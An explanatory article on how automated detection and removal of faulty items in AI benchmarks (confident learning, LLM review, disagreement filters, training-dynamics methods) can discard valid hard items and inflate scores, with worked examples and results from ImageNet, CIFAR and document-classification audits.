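# When automated cleaning of evaluation sets removes the hardest and most informative cases

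## How test sets are cleaned and how dropping items changes a score

A test set, or benchmark, is a fixed collection of questions, images or tasks that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. Each entry, called an item, pairs an input, such as an arithmetic problem or a photograph, with an answer key, which can be a label, a reference answer or, for programming tasks, a set of unit tests that the submitted code must pass. A grader, usually a short program and sometimes another language model, compares the model's output with the key. The model's score is the share of items it gets right. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, and buyers and safety researchers read them as evidence of ability or risk.

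Test sets contain mistakes, and finding them by hand is slow. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026), seven annotators spent about two years reviewing a collection of 400,000 scanned pages that researchers use to test document classifiers. Builders therefore use detectors, automatic methods that flag the items most likely to be faulty. But detectors also flag valid hard items, whose answer key is correct but which most models get wrong. Some of these are highly informative, meaning that they help distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. Deleting valid hard items raises scores even though no model has improved.

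### Wrong keys, ambiguous questions and faulty grading

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) sorts faulty items into wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions and grading problems.

Some answer keys are obviously wrong. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) shows a school arithmetic problem that mentions 14 bags of cookies and then asks how many bags there are, but the key is 2. Other errors arise in transcription. In a Thai exam that Truong and colleagues examined, text-recognition software had apparently misread the Thai numeral seven as three, which made the option marked correct false. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces mistakes in older test sets into newer ones built from them, sometimes across many variants of the same item.

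An item is ambiguous if informed people can reasonably give different answers to it. For example, one physics question asked for the lowest energy of a magnetic system without specifying which of two standard conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. Questions that contradict themselves or refer to a missing diagram are also ambiguous because they have no single defensible answer.

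A grading problem occurs when the question and answer key are both sound but the grader rejects a correct answer. Truong and colleagues found one grader that accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". They checked the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, as graded by one public leaderboard. About 30 were faulty, and 93% of those faults were grading problems.

Faulty questions, answer keys and graders can account for nearly all of a strong model's apparent failures. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine 250 questions from four physics tests. Every attempt at these questions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. The physicists blamed the question or its key in 143 cases, the grader in 95 and the model in 12, so treating all 250 failures as suspect would have been right 95% of the time.

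### Three ways of finding suspect items

Some detectors use a model's confidence. An image classifier, for example, assigns a probability to every possible label, and the detector flags an item when the model gives the label in the key a low probability and another label a high one. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, ran one such method, confident learning, on ten well-known test sets and had people check the flagged items. The detector's precision, the share of flagged items that were real errors, averaged 51%. Its recall is the share of all faulty items that it flags.

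Other builders ask a language model to judge each item. Truong and colleagues give the model the question, the key and several sample answers. The model labels the item valid or invalid, names the kind of fault and gives a short reason, which a human expert then checks. BenchGuard, the tool described in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), audits tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. It reports each finding with the language model's own estimate of the probability that the defect is real. The tool labels findings by this estimate, so "confirmed" means that the model put the probability at 0.8 or above, while "possible" means that it put the probability between 0.3 and 0.54 and the finding needs human review.

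A disagreement filter removes items on which people, or models, give different answers. Northcutt and colleagues applied one to the flagged items, removing an item from the corrected test set when their five raters reached no majority for a single label. Vendrow and colleagues used disagreement only to choose which items to inspect by hand. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected every item where at least one model's answer differed from the answer key. They expected models to disagree with the key when it was wrong and with one another when a question was badly written. They acknowledge that this method misses an ambiguous question if every model happens to read it the way its author did.

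Two related methods have their own literature. Item response statistics are used to find items whose pattern of right and wrong answers across many models does not fit the rest of the test. Failure screens reverse the usual aim by keeping only the items that chosen models get wrong.

### Drop, repair, keep or review

The builder can drop a flagged item, keep it unchanged, or repair it by correcting the answer key, the wording or the grader. The builder can also send the item to a person who chooses among these options.

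Even careful reviewers mostly remove flawed items instead of repairing them. Vendrow and colleagues cleaned 14 text-based tests, removing 310 of 3,062 items as badly written and correcting the answer key for 26. Their reason was practical. For example, one question referred to a curve's equations without giving them, so repairing it would have meant inventing a new problem.

Reviewers with enough expertise can repair more questions than they exclude. Ansari and colleagues repaired 29 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, and excluded only one. For the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, the same team chose to exclude questions rather than repair them, and removed 86 of 202. The difference came from the policy for each test, so the number of questions removed is a poor guide to how many were beyond repair.

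### Why disagreement with the key is weak evidence

A detector that flags an item whenever a model's answer differs from the key flags four kinds of cases alike: the key is wrong and the model is right, the model is wrong and the key is right, both are wrong, or the question has two good answers. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) points out that an image classifier fails both when the picture is hard and when the label is false, so counting failures cannot separate the two. High confidence in a different answer does not show that the label is false, because models can be confidently wrong about unusual cases. Confident learning can flag, for instance, a valid image of a runway seen through a cockpit window, which is correctly labeled "airplane".

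A flag is more likely to mark a faulty item when the test is easy for the model behind the detector. In an invented test of 1,000 items, 50 have wrong answer keys, and the model's answers match none of them. If the model fails 2% of the 950 valid items, the detector flags the 50 faulty items and 19 valid ones, a precision of 72%. If the model fails 40% of the valid items, the same detector flags the 50 faulty items and 380 valid ones, and precision falls to 12%. Truong and colleagues likewise recommend language-model review for finding wrong keys and ambiguous questions when a test is saturated, meaning the best models already score close to 100%.

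*Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023) gives a theoretical basis for this difficulty. It examines when true labels can be recovered from labels that are sometimes wrong. In one example with three classes, annotators choose the labels with probabilities of 25%, 45% and 30%. Those figures fit true class probabilities of about 18%, 59% and 23% under one pattern of labelling mistakes, and 13%, 70% and 17% equally well under another. A single label per item is not enough to tell which is correct. Under the paper's statistical model, an item with C possible classes needs at least 2C - 1 labels, or three for a yes-or-no question and seven for a question with four options. The paper is about training data, but a test item with one answer key has the same problem, and adding one model's answer gives it only two labels.

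Detectors get round this by making extra assumptions, for instance that items a model fits easily have correct labels. Nguyen and colleagues warn that detectors using this assumption tend to overlook the hard, informative examples near the boundary between classes.

Polling more models helps less than their number suggests, because the theorem requires independent labels. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured shared mistakes among language-model judges and found that judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company. Ten models that reject an answer key may therefore provide much less evidence than ten independent labels would.

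Automated cleaning can also miss wrong labels. If a model has learned the same mistake that appears in the answer key, its prediction matches the wrong label and the item isn't flagged. In the document collection RVL-CDIP, many errors follow a consistent pattern that models learn in training. Larson and Leach found that confident learning caught only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels in its test pages.

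### The arithmetic of dropping

Suppose that a detector flags a share f of the items in a test. Let A be a model's accuracy on the unflagged items, and B its accuracy on the flagged items once every key among them is right. If the builder drops the flagged items, the score is simply A. If the builder repairs the faulty ones and keeps the rest, the score is an average of the two accuracies, weighted by the share of items in each group:

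repaired score = (1 - f)A + fB

Subtracting this from A gives the amount by which dropping overstates the repaired score:

A - (1 - f)A - fB = f(A - B)

This quantity is the inflation, the part of a score's rise after cleaning that comes from dropping items that were valid or could have been repaired. It grows with the number of items flagged and with how much worse the model does on them than on the rest. If the model's accuracy on the flagged items (B) equals its accuracy on the rest (A), dropping them causes no inflation. If B is higher than A, dropping them understates the model's accuracy. Questions that nobody can repair have no correct answer to score, so they are left out of both versions of the test and do not count towards f.

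In an invented example, a test has 1,000 items and a detector flags 100 of them, of which 50 are faulty and 50 are valid but hard. This even split is close to the average precision that Northcutt and colleagues measured. A model answers 720 of the 900 unflagged items and 5 of the 50 hard ones correctly. It gets no credit on the 50 faulty items before their answer keys are corrected, and credit for 30 of them afterward.

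The original score is 725 out of 1,000, or 72.5%. Dropping the flagged items raises it to 720 out of 900, or 80.0%, while repairing them raises it to 755 out of 1,000, or 75.5%. With f = 0.10, A = 0.80 and B = 35/100 = 0.35, the formula gives 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.35), or 4.5 percentage points. This is the part of the 7.5-point gain from dropping that overstates the model's accuracy, since repair raises the score by only 3.0 points.

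Deleting the hard items accounts for 3.5 of the 4.5 points. The remaining point comes from deleting the faulty items, because the model gets only 60% of them right after repair, compared with 80% of the unflagged items. Even if the detector never flagged a valid item, dropping faulty items that could have been repaired would inflate the score somewhat. With only the 50 faulty items removed, this model would score 76.3%.

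RVL-CDIP is a real case where both scores are known. Human reviewers found and corrected wrong labels on 1,166 test pages, so f is about 3.2% of the 36,446 pages in the repaired test. LayoutLMv3, a model that reads both the text and the layout of a page, scored 97.2% with those pages dropped and chose the corrected category on 15.7% of them. The formula predicts an inflation of 2.6 points, which matches the repaired score of 94.6%. The model had scored 94.8% on the original test, so repairing the labels lowered its score by 0.2 points, whereas dropping the pages raised it by 2.4.

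LayoutLMv3 had trained on labels with the same errors, and on about three-quarters of the corrected pages it still gave the old, wrong category, so difficulty does not explain that low B. Dropping the pages instead of repairing them raised LayoutLMv3's score by 2.6 points. It barely changed the score of ALIGN, an image-and-text model that had never trained on the collection, which scored 51.0% with the pages dropped and 51.2% with them repaired.

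### When the scored model resembles the detector

B depends on the model being tested as well as on the items, and it tends to be lower when that model resembles the one behind the detector. A detector that looks for disagreement with the answer key flags a valid item only if its own model gets that item wrong, though it may not flag every such item. A tested model that makes the same mistakes will also get the flagged valid items wrong, while an unrelated model is more likely to get them right. The table extends the invented example to three models that score the same on the 900 unflagged items and on the 50 repaired ones, and differ only on the 50 valid hard items.

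| Invented model | Hard items right | Original score | After dropping | After repair | B | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector's own model | 0 of 50 | 72.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% | 30% | 5.0 points |
| The model of the example | 5 of 50 | 72.5% | 80.0% | 75.5% | 35% | 4.5 points |
| An unrelated model | 25 of 50 | 74.5% | 80.0% | 77.5% | 55% | 2.5 points |

After the builder drops the items, all three models tie at 80.0%. The unrelated model loses its 2.5-point lead over the detector's own model because that lead came entirely from the deleted items. In the table, the detector flags only some of the items where its model disagrees with the key. If it flagged all of them and the builder dropped them, its own model would score 100%, however weak it was.

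Real models do share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one leaderboard of four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the wrong options would produce 33%. Pairs from the same company agreed somewhat more, and so did pairs of accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. Part of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key, since two models that both know the true answer will be marked wrong for the same choice. Such errors could inflate the 60% figure, but they cast less doubt on the finding that models agree more often than chance.

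Repairing the answer key can still distort scores if a model supplies the new answers. Kim and colleagues also scored models against another model's answers instead of the official key. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the one supplying the answers, especially those from the same company, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct.

The physics audit shows how the overlap can arise unintentionally. On four of its six tests, Ansari and colleagues examined only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed in earlier runs, and GPT-5.6-Sol was also one of the models they scored afterwards. Faulty questions that it had passed stayed in the test, even if a rival had failed them. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose by 31.4 points, compared with 28.6 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 23.9 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On CMT-Benchmark, where the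 experts examined every question and repaired most of them, GPT-5.6-Sol gained the least of the three. This pattern only suggests that the selection helped GPT-5.6-Sol, because the model also gained the most on CritPt, where the audit did not depend on its failures.

Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the scores before and after exclusion come from different sets of questions, but reply that in many cases the model had solved the problem correctly and the reference answer was wrong. That would put B well above zero. Their reply matters a lot for the Humanity's Last Exam questions, because 43% of them were excluded. If all the excluded questions were repairable, every 10 points by which B falls short of A would add 4.3 points of inflation.

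## Confident learning on ten standard test sets

In 2021, Northcutt and colleagues reported that confident learning had a precision of 51%, averaged over ten test sets. The models they used are long out of date, but they also published how many flagged items in each test set turned out to be valid. One can use those counts to work out how many valid items automatic deletion would have removed.

### How the method works

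Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang designed the method in *Confident Learning* (2019) to clean training data. It uses each item's existing label and a model's probability for every possible label.

The probabilities must be out-of-sample, meaning that the model has not trained on the item whose label it predicts. Otherwise it may have memorized a wrong label. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on a set with 39% of its labels wrong, and by the end of training its predictions differed from only 0.6% of the labels. Cross-validation avoids this problem by splitting the items into, say, four parts, training a model on three of them, predicting the labels of the fourth, and repeating until every item has a prediction.

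The rest of the procedure is counting. Here it is on an invented set of ten photographs, five labeled "cat" and five labeled "dog".

| Photo | Given label | P(cat) | P(dog) | Counted as | Margin | True class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cat | 0.9 | 0.1 | cat | 0.8 | cat |
| B | cat | 0.9 | 0.1 | cat | 0.8 | cat |
| C | cat | 0.8 | 0.2 | cat | 0.6 | cat |
| D | cat | 0.6 | 0.4 | not counted | 0.2 | dog |
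| E | cat | 0.1 | 0.9 | dog | −0.8 | dog |
| F | dog | 0.1 | 0.9 | dog | 0.8 | dog |
| G | dog | 0.2 | 0.8 | dog | 0.6 | dog |
| H | dog | 0.2 | 0.8 | dog | 0.6 | dog |
| I | dog | 0.3 | 0.7 | dog | 0.4 | dog |
| J | dog | 0.8 | 0.2 | cat | −0.6 | dog |

First, each class gets a threshold equal to the average probability the model gives that class on items carrying its label. For "cat" this is the average of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, or 0.66. For "dog" it is 0.68. A class therefore gets a higher threshold if the model is habitually overconfident about it.

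Next, the method fills in a table of given labels against estimated true labels, called the confident joint. An item counts as a dog if its dog probability reaches the dog threshold, regardless of its label. If an item reaches several thresholds, the method chooses the class with the highest probability, and if it reaches none, the method leaves it out. Among the photos labeled "cat", three count as cats, one counts as a dog, and photo D is left out. Among those labeled "dog", four count as dogs and one as a cat.

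The method then scales each row so that it adds up to the number of items with that label. The "cat" row of 3 and 1 becomes 3.75 and 1.25, and the "dog" row already adds up to five. The estimated number of errors is the total for items whose given and estimated labels differ, which is 1.25 + 1 = 2.25.

Finally, the method ranks all items by margin, which is the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other label. It then flags the items with the lowest margins, flagging as many items as it estimated there were errors. The estimate here is 2.25, which rounds to two, so it flags E and J.

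E is a dog with the wrong label. J is a correctly labeled dog, perhaps photographed from behind, that the model classifies as a cat. D is another mislabeled dog, which the method misses. So the estimate of two errors is right even though one of the two flags is wrong. Li, Fan and colleagues show that, in general, the share of items flagged equals the true share of errors multiplied by recall and divided by precision. Here recall and precision are both 50%, so they cancel out. If a builder knows that about 6% of a test set's labels are wrong and the detector flags about 6%, the match doesn't show whether the flags are right.

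### The assumption about errors

Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the item's true class. Under this assumption, a leopard can be more likely to be labeled "jaguar" than "bathtub", but a leopard half hidden by leaves is no more likely to be mislabeled than one in plain view.

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang prove that under this assumption the method can find every wrong label without flagging any correct ones. In the simplest version of the proof, the model's probabilities must match the true labeling rates for the item's class. If 10% of leopards are labeled "jaguar", the model must give "jaguar" a probability of 0.1 on every leopard. All leopards are then equally easy, so this version applies only to a test set with no valid hard items. A later version lets the probabilities vary from item to item, provided no error moves a probability across its class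 threshold.

Their scored experiments also satisfied the assumption. They randomly switched labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, at rates that depended only on the class.

Appendix D of the 2021 study describes two ways the method fails when the model's errors are larger than the proof allows, and the toy set contains both. Seven of its photographs show dogs, and two of those are labeled "cat", so the ideal probabilities for any dog photograph are 5/7 (0.71) for "dog" and 2/7 (0.29) for "cat".

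- The probability of the true class can fall below its threshold. Photo D's dog probability could have dropped 0.03 below the ideal without harm, but it dropped by 0.31, and the method missed the wrong label.
- The probability of some other class can rise to its threshold. Photo J's cat probability needed to be 0.37 too high to cause a false count, and it was 0.51 too high.

In both cases the cause is the model's own error on that particular item, and a model is most likely to make such errors on unusual items. The valid images that Northcutt and colleagues found among the flags fit this pattern. They include a small part of an antique sewing machine, a drinking straw used as a pole in a miniature village, a badly drawn 5, and a male whose exact age nobody could tell from the picture. Some of this variety was intentional. The original labelers of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000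 classes, were told to accept objects regardless of clutter or how much of the object was hidden, to "ensure diversity".

### What the crowd workers found

Six of the ten test sets contain images, three contain text and one contains audio. Northcutt and colleagues spent $1,623 to have flagged items checked by workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The workers checked every flagged item in eight of the collections and a random sample in the two largest, QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews. Five workers reviewed each item. They saw the given label and the detector's predicted label, with example images of both classes, and chose one label, both or neither. The researchers counted a flag as confirmed if fewer than three of the five workers chose the given label.

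The table's last column gives the share of valid items a builder would have lost by deleting everything the detector flagged. All unflagged items count as valid, and the figures for the two sampled collections are estimates.

| Test set | Content | Flags checked | Valid | New label agreed | Valid items lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 100 | 85 | 10 | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | photos, 10 classes | 275 | 221 | 18 | 2.2% |
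| CIFAR-100 | photos, 100 classes | 2,235 | 1,650 | 318 | 17.5% |
| Caltech-256 | photos, 256 classes | 2,360 | 1,902 | 221 | 6.5% |
| ImageNet | photos, 1,000 classes | 5,440 | 2,524 | 1,428 | 5.4% |
| QuickDraw | doodles | 2,500 | 630 | 1,047 | 3.8% |
| 20news | newsgroup posts | 93 | 11 | 22 | 0.1% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 1,310 | 585 | 173 | 2.4% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 1,000 | 268 | 302 | 1.5% |
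| AudioSet | sound clips | 307 | 32 | not given | 0.2% |

The confirmation rate averaged 51% but ranged from 15% on MNIST to 90% on AudioSet. These figures use a broad definition of a confirmed flag, which includes items on which the workers reached no majority. Such items made up 552 of the 725 confirmed errors on IMDB and 43 of the 82 on 20news. The IMDB key comes from the star rating that the reviewer gave the film, and the 20news key is the newsgroup in which the post appeared. Both keys record facts, so when the workers split, the text is ambiguous but the key isn't false.

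Leaving out the cases without a majority lowers the average precision from 47% to 26% on the nine test sets with a breakdown. Workers agreed on a specific new label for only about 19% of the flags.

### What deletion on the flag alone would have cost

On CIFAR-100, deleting every flagged image would have removed 1,650 valid images and 585 faulty ones. On CIFAR-10, a higher proportion of the flagged images were valid (221 of 275), but the detector flagged so few that deleting them would have changed the test little. ImageNet would have lost 2,524 valid images and 2,916 faulty ones. On 20news, deletion would have done almost no harm, since only 11 of the 93 flagged posts were valid.

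The inflation formula, f(A − B), gives the effect on a score, with f now the share of valid items lost and B the model's accuracy on those items. Suppose a model resembling the detector gets 80% of the unflagged images right but only 10% of the valid flagged ones. On CIFAR-100 it would score 80.0% if the builder deleted every flagged image and 67.7% if the builder kept the valid ones, an inflation of 12.3 points. The same accuracies would inflate the score by 3.8 points on ImageNet and 0.1 points on 20news.

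This order does not follow from precision alone. The detector's precision was lowest on MNIST of the ten test sets, but it flagged only 1% of the images there. On CIFAR-100 it flagged 22%, far more than the share that the workers confirmed as mislabeled.

Northcutt and colleagues kept the flagged items that proved valid and corrected the labels on which workers agreed. Their corrected ImageNet score leaves out 1,488 images, slightly more than half of the confirmed errors. Workers reached no majority on 598 of these images, while a majority judged that both labels fit 597 and that neither fit 293. The researchers excluded all 1,488 because they saw no clear way to score an item whose true label is uncertain. A grader could have accepted either answer for the 597 images that show both objects. Images without a majority raise the harder question of how to treat minority opinions among raters,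 which matters more in toxicity tests.

Some of the corrections were wrong as well. The workers accepted the detector's suggestion to change the label on one ImageNet photograph from "tick" to "scorpion", but the animal is a camel spider. The documentation for Cleanlab, the software package that implements confident learning, warns against adopting the suggested labels blindly because many may be wrong.

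### What experts found, and what the detector missed

Three of the researchers and an experienced labeler then reviewed a sample of ImageNet. They took one unflagged image from each of the 1,000 classes and one flagged image from each of the 934 classes that had any. The reviewers did not know which images had been flagged. They looked up unfamiliar classes and spent an average of 67 seconds on each image, compared with 5 for the crowd workers. They initially disagreed on 23% of the images and settled those by discussion.

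The experts judged 58.7% of the flagged images valid. Crowd workers had accepted the given label for 51.5% of the same images, so careful review accepted some labels that quick review had rejected. But the experts also found that 16% of the unflagged images were faulty. A flagged image was therefore only 2.6 times as likely to be faulty as an unflagged one.

Most of the faulty images that the detector missed had more than one good label. Of the 160 it missed, 91 fit both the given label and an alternative, 37 fit neither, and only 32 had a plainly wrong label with an obvious replacement.

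The 16% rate implies about 7,100 missed faults across all 44,560 unflagged images. The researchers therefore raised their estimate of ImageNet's error rate from 6% to about 20%, a figure that does not reflect later relabelings of the collection. By this estimate, confident learning's recall was between 24% and 29%, depending on whether the experts or the crowd decide which flagged images were faulty. Deleting all the flagged images would have removed thousands of valid ones while leaving most of the faulty images in the test set.

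Larson and Leach could measure recall directly because people had reviewed every page of their document collection. They repeated the experiment with eleven models, and precision ranged from 40% to 57%, close to the 2021 average. The most accurate model had the highest precision but the lowest recall, at 10.5%. A simpler method, flagging every page where the model's prediction differed from the label, found between 24% and 38% of the wrong labels, with a precision of 38% to 53%. On this collection, the thresholds and counting raised precision slightly but left many errors undetected.

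Confident learning does much better when wrong labels are common. Li, Fan and colleagues ran it on 11 sets of training labels with error rates from about 5% to 60%, and measured an average precision of 85%. It also flagged 4.6% of the original CIFAR-100 training labels, which they treated as clean. Some of those flags may have been correct, since the 2021 study confirmed errors in 5.9% of the CIFAR-100 test labels.

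### Stable rankings overall, reversed rankings on the corrected items

Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 ImageNet models before and after the corrections, and the overall ranking hardly changed. But on the 1,428 images with a corrected label, switching from the old labels to the new ones nearly reversed the ranking. NASNet-large, a big model for its time, fell from 1st to 29th, while ResNet-18, a much smaller model, rose from last to first.

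Both results hold because the corrected images make up 2.9% of the corrected test set. ResNet-18 got 82.4% of them right and NASNet got 66.3%, but that 16-point lead adds only about half a point to overall accuracy. The corrected images would have to make up about 9% of the test set before ResNet-18 overtook even the larger ResNet-50.

The researchers suggest that large models learn the systematic mistakes in the labels. NASNet reproduced the old, wrong label on 19.6% of the images and ResNet-18 on 6.5%. LayoutLMv3 did the same on the document collection, where it mostly repeated the wrong categories it had trained on.

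The way the researchers chose these images may also have contributed to the reversal. Every corrected label was the detector's suggestion, so the set contains only images on which the detector disagreed with the original label and the workers agreed with the detector. The ImageNet detector was a ResNet-50, and a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 took the top two places. This can't be the whole explanation, because a second version of ResNet-50, from a different software library, came 28th. The researchers found a similar reversal on CIFAR-10, but that comparison used only 18 images. On ImageNet the reversal disappeared when they counted a model as right if the correct label was among its five best guesses.

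So the study gives little reason to think that these errors misled anyone about which ImageNet model was best. The reversal matters more for test sets with many more errors, and for anyone who reports scores only on the corrected items.

### Do detectors flag rare classes and groups more often?

A model tends to give low probabilities to a rare class because it has seen few examples of it. *Learning from Noisy Labels for Long-tailed Data via Optimal Transport* (2024) and *CARE* (2026) both assume that ordinary filters mistake correctly labeled items of rare classes for errors. Confident learning guards against this by giving classes with low probabilities a low threshold. In the 2021 procedure, however, the thresholds determine only how many items the method flags. It chooses which items to flag by ranking raw margins across the whole test set, which again puts rare classes at a disadvantage.

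Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, measured the effect on 19 data sets of text and tables. They ranked training items with four detectors, including a simplified form of confident learning that uses only the average probability of the given label. They then removed the most suspect items first, which removed items of the rarer classes faster than the rest.

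One of their examples is a collection of text messages, 90% legitimate and 10% spam. The researchers replaced the original labels with the output of simple keyword rules, which make mistakes. The five messages whose labels the detector rated least reliable were all labeled "spam", and three of them really were spam. Deleting them would have left fewer examples of the class that a spam filter is meant to catch.

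The remedy was calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities until they match how often it is right. With calibrated models, the cleaning removed items from rare and common classes at the same rate. In the text-message example, the top two suspects were now spam messages labeled "legitimate". Calibration needed only a few dozen extra labeled items to help. But the comparison across the 19 data sets counts all removed items, not just correctly labeled ones, so part of the original imbalance could reflect more label errors in the rare classes.

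The document collection allows a cleaner comparison because people have checked every label and its 16 categories are almost equal in size, so rarity can't explain the differences between them. The precision and flag rates that Larson and Leach report for each category imply that confident learning flagged roughly 8% of the correctly labeled scientific reports and 7% of the correctly labeled presentations, but only 0.3% of the correctly labeled emails. Emails probably look alike, whereas a presentation page can resemble an article or a form. Deleting the flagged pages would have made the test easier by removing the less typical pages of the harder categories.

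The evidence on groups of people is thinner and more mixed. Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues examined five data sets to see whether common error detectors, including confident learning, flag records more often by sex, race or age. Missing values were more frequent among historically disadvantaged groups, but they found no general link between data problems and group membership. Even if a detector flags 5% of the records in each of two groups, its flags could be mostly correct in one group and mostly wrong in the other.

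*Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (2023) shows how that could happen. In its artificial data, most label errors are missed positives in the minority group and false positives in the majority group, which breaks the assumption that errors depend only on the true class. Running confident learning separately on each group found more of the wrong labels and flagged fewer correct ones than running it once on everyone. The experiment does not show how common this problem is in real data.

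### Telling hard items from mislabeled ones during training

Confident learning uses a single prediction for each item. Another family of methods tracks each item through training, on the theory that a model learns easy items early, valid hard items late, and mislabeled items last, because similar items with correct labels train it to predict the correct label instead.

The best-known of these methods, area under the margin, measures the gap between the model's raw score for the given label and its highest score for any other label after each pass through the training data, then averages the gaps. In a hypothetical run of four passes, an easy image might have gaps of 2, 4, 5 and 5, which average 4. A hard but correctly labeled image with gaps of −2, 0, 2 and 4 would average 1, and a mislabeled image with gaps of −4, −3, −2 and 1 would average −2. All three gaps are positive after the final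 pass, so the finished model would predict the given label for every image, including the mislabeled one. But a correctly labeled image that the model learns only on the final pass could average as low as the mislabeled one.

Builders set a cutoff by planting errors. *DynClean* (2025) describes a version in which they create items with labels known to be false, train on them with the rest, and treat as mislabeled any real item that scores as badly as the planted ones.

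Tests with randomly switched labels make area under the margin look very good. *LiLAW* (2025) randomly switched half of the labels in CIFAR-100. Area under the margin scored the wrong label worse than the right one in about 96% of pairs, while dataset maps, another training-based method, did so in 50% to 70%, where 50% is chance. But a random switch usually produces an absurd error, such as a truck labeled "tulip", that few valid items resemble.

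Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, set a harder task, working mainly with medical images and switching labels toward classes that a reference model tends to confuse. They also proposed a score based on entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over the possible labels. Entropy alone was inadequate because the curves for a mislabeled mole and a correctly labeled but difficult one were nearly identical. Their method therefore counts entropy as positive when the model's prediction matches the label and negative when it does not, then adds up these values over training. A correctly labeled but difficult image starts with negative values and gains positive ones later, while a mislabeled image mostly stays negative.

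The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. F1 always lies between the two, so a score of 48% means at least one of them is 48% or lower.

| Images and share of wrong labels | Confident learning | Area under the margin | Signed entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, 10% | 38% | 43% | 48% |
| Skin lesions, 50% | 43% | 71% | 80% |
| Retina photographs, 10% | 34% | 41% | 47% |
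| Prostate tissue, 10% | 52% | 61% | 73% |
| Chest X-rays, real errors | 69% | 80% | 84% |
| CIFAR-100 relabeled by people, about 40% | 68% | 75% | 81% |

Both training-based methods beat confident learning in every row. They still do poorly on skin lesions and retina photographs when only 10% of the labels are wrong, and many test sets have a lower error rate than that. F1 counts all false flags equally, so it doesn't show how many are valid hard images. Li, Zheng and colleagues exclude ambiguous images from the scope of their method.

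Changing the training procedure can widen the separation between correct and wrong labels. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) found that their margins overlap moderately under ordinary training, and it reduced the overlap with two loss functions that give little weight to items that are difficult for the model. Because these functions reduce the weight regardless of why an item is difficult, they may also stop the model from learning valid hard items that it would otherwise have learned late in training.

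All these methods also require training a model on the items being checked. That is feasible for 50,000 photographs but much less so for a few hundred exam questions.

Li, Fan and colleagues propose a detector that uses only the trained model. For each training item, it computes the gradient, the change to the network's weights that would make the given label more probable, and examines where in the network that change would fall rather than its size. It repeats the calculation with the most similar other class as the label and flags the item if that class fits better. Its precision averaged 94%, compared with 85% for confident learning on the same data, and it flagged 1.0% of the original CIFAR-100 labels instead of 4.6%.

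The gain came with more missed errors, mostly among items that are easy to confuse. On a version of CIFAR-100 relabeled by people, the detector caught 54% of the wrong labels that named a class from a different broad category, but only 28% of those that named a closely related class. On a version of CIFAR-10 with labels from individual annotators, it caught 39% of the errors on images where at least 90% of annotators chose the true class, and 11% to 18% on more disputed images. Deleting the test items it flags would remove fewer valid hard ones, but many of the faulty items left would be among the hardest to tell from valid ones.

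## Test sets built from items that models fail

When the best models score close to 100% on a test, builders sometimes make a harder one with a failure screen, which keeps only the items that chosen models get wrong. An automated error detector that flagged every disagreement between those models and the answer key would delete the same items. Checking the kept items by hand therefore also shows what the detector would have deleted.

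Guo ran hundreds of such screens on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which researchers use as its test set. The study covers 103 public image classifiers, and its main results come from 66 trained on ImageNet's own labels. Guo used another 36, trained mostly on other and often much larger collections, to test whether the results held for new models.

### Two human relabelings of ImageNet

To tell hard images from mislabeled ones, Guo relied on two projects that had already relabeled the whole validation set. For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020), raters accepted or rejected labels that models had proposed, so the new labels could not include a correct label that no model had proposed.

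*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes a relabeling done from scratch, and Guo treats the resulting labels as the main standard. Seven trained annotators drew a box around every object that a viewer notices immediately. They labeled related classes together, wrote a definition for each class before labeling it, and could consult model suggestions and a wildlife website with expert-verified photographs. One snake's label changed from "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder", a species that looks almost identical to a non-expert, after the team traced the photograph to a biologist in Utah.

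The team found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images had more than one valid label, and 3.8% of the images showed nothing from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Guo puts the share of wrong labels at 11.1%, after excluding the 2% of images the annotators were unsure about.

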